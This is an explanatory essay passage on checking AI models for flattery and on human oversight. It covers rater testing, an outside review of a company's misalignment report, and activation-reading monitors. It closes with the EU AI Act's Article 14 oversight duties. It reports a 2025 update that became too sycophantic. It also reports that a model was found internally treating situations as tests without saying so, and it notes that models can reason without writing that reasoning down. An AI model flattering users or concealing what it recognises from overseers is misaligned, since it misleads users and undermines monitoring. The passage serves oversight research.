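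If AI use made raters slightly worse at noticing flattery, training could therefore magnify the effect and produce models that flatter people more. But there is no evidence that users had lost skill when the 2025 update became too sycophantic. They gave a thumbs-up to replies they liked. Developers can reduce the problem by asking raters a more specific question, such as whether a reply mentions the other person's side of a quarrel, because answering it requires careful reading more than social judgment.

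### Checks that don't rely on social intuition

Even if Anna isn't good at spotting flattery, she can test her chatbot by describing the quarrel again as if she were her brother. If it supports whoever is typing, she should give its verdict little weight. Researchers do something similar on a larger scale when they compare AI models' verdicts on thousands of disputes with those of human readers.

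Companies can also ask outsiders to check their work, but such checks can be limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model acts against what its developers intend. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, METR did not change its conclusions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. Outside testers should be able to find more if they can examine the model directly instead of only reading the company's account of it.

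Other checks look inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into readable text. One copy of the model describes the numbers in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstruction more accurate, so the description has to contain information about the model's internal activity.

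The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without any mention of this in its written output. Someone reading that output could not have noticed it, however good their social judgment. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. A plausible description could still be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

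Such tools may become more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers expect to catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey writes that the change makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity.

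In principle, a monitor of this kind might detect that a model's internal activity represents a user as mistaken while its reply agrees with him. It couldn't determine whether the reply was wrong. If a user whose father died yesterday says he did everything he could, agreeing may be kind. Someone still has to decide when comfort becomes flattery, and the users who compared validation to therapy would decide differently from those who found it alarming.

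So these checks can't replace social judgment entirely, but they change who needs it. If a small number of people wrote good tests and monitoring rules, millions of users wouldn't each have to spot every manipulative reply. Training those people and checking their judgment would be much easier than doing the same for everyone who uses a chatbot, but their mistakes would also be more serious.

### What European law asks of overseers

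Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias
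- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- intervene or stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is, or is part of, a product covered by certain EU safety laws. The chatbot Anna uses for advice about her brother doesn't obviously belong in either group. Maria's AI counsellor might, for instance if regulators treated it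 as a medical device.

Article 14 deals directly with deference, but doesn't address whether overseers keep practising the work they supervise. Someone could understand automation bias and still be unable to recognise a client in danger. The same amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff knowledge. Companies used to have to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. According to FPF, they now only have to help staff develop that knowledge, and don't have to guarantee any particular level.

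Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it either. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects other causes of over-reliance, including the setting people work in. If Maria has ninety seconds for each transcript, a warning about automation bias won't give her time to read them properly. The analysis also finds that the duty to make people aware of the bias would be hard to enforce.

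*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but not that Maria would know when to press it. The service could test this by mixing transcripts with known problems into her normal work and counting how many she catches. Bainbridge warns that operators lose trust in a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often, so the service should tell Maria in advance that some transcripts are tests.
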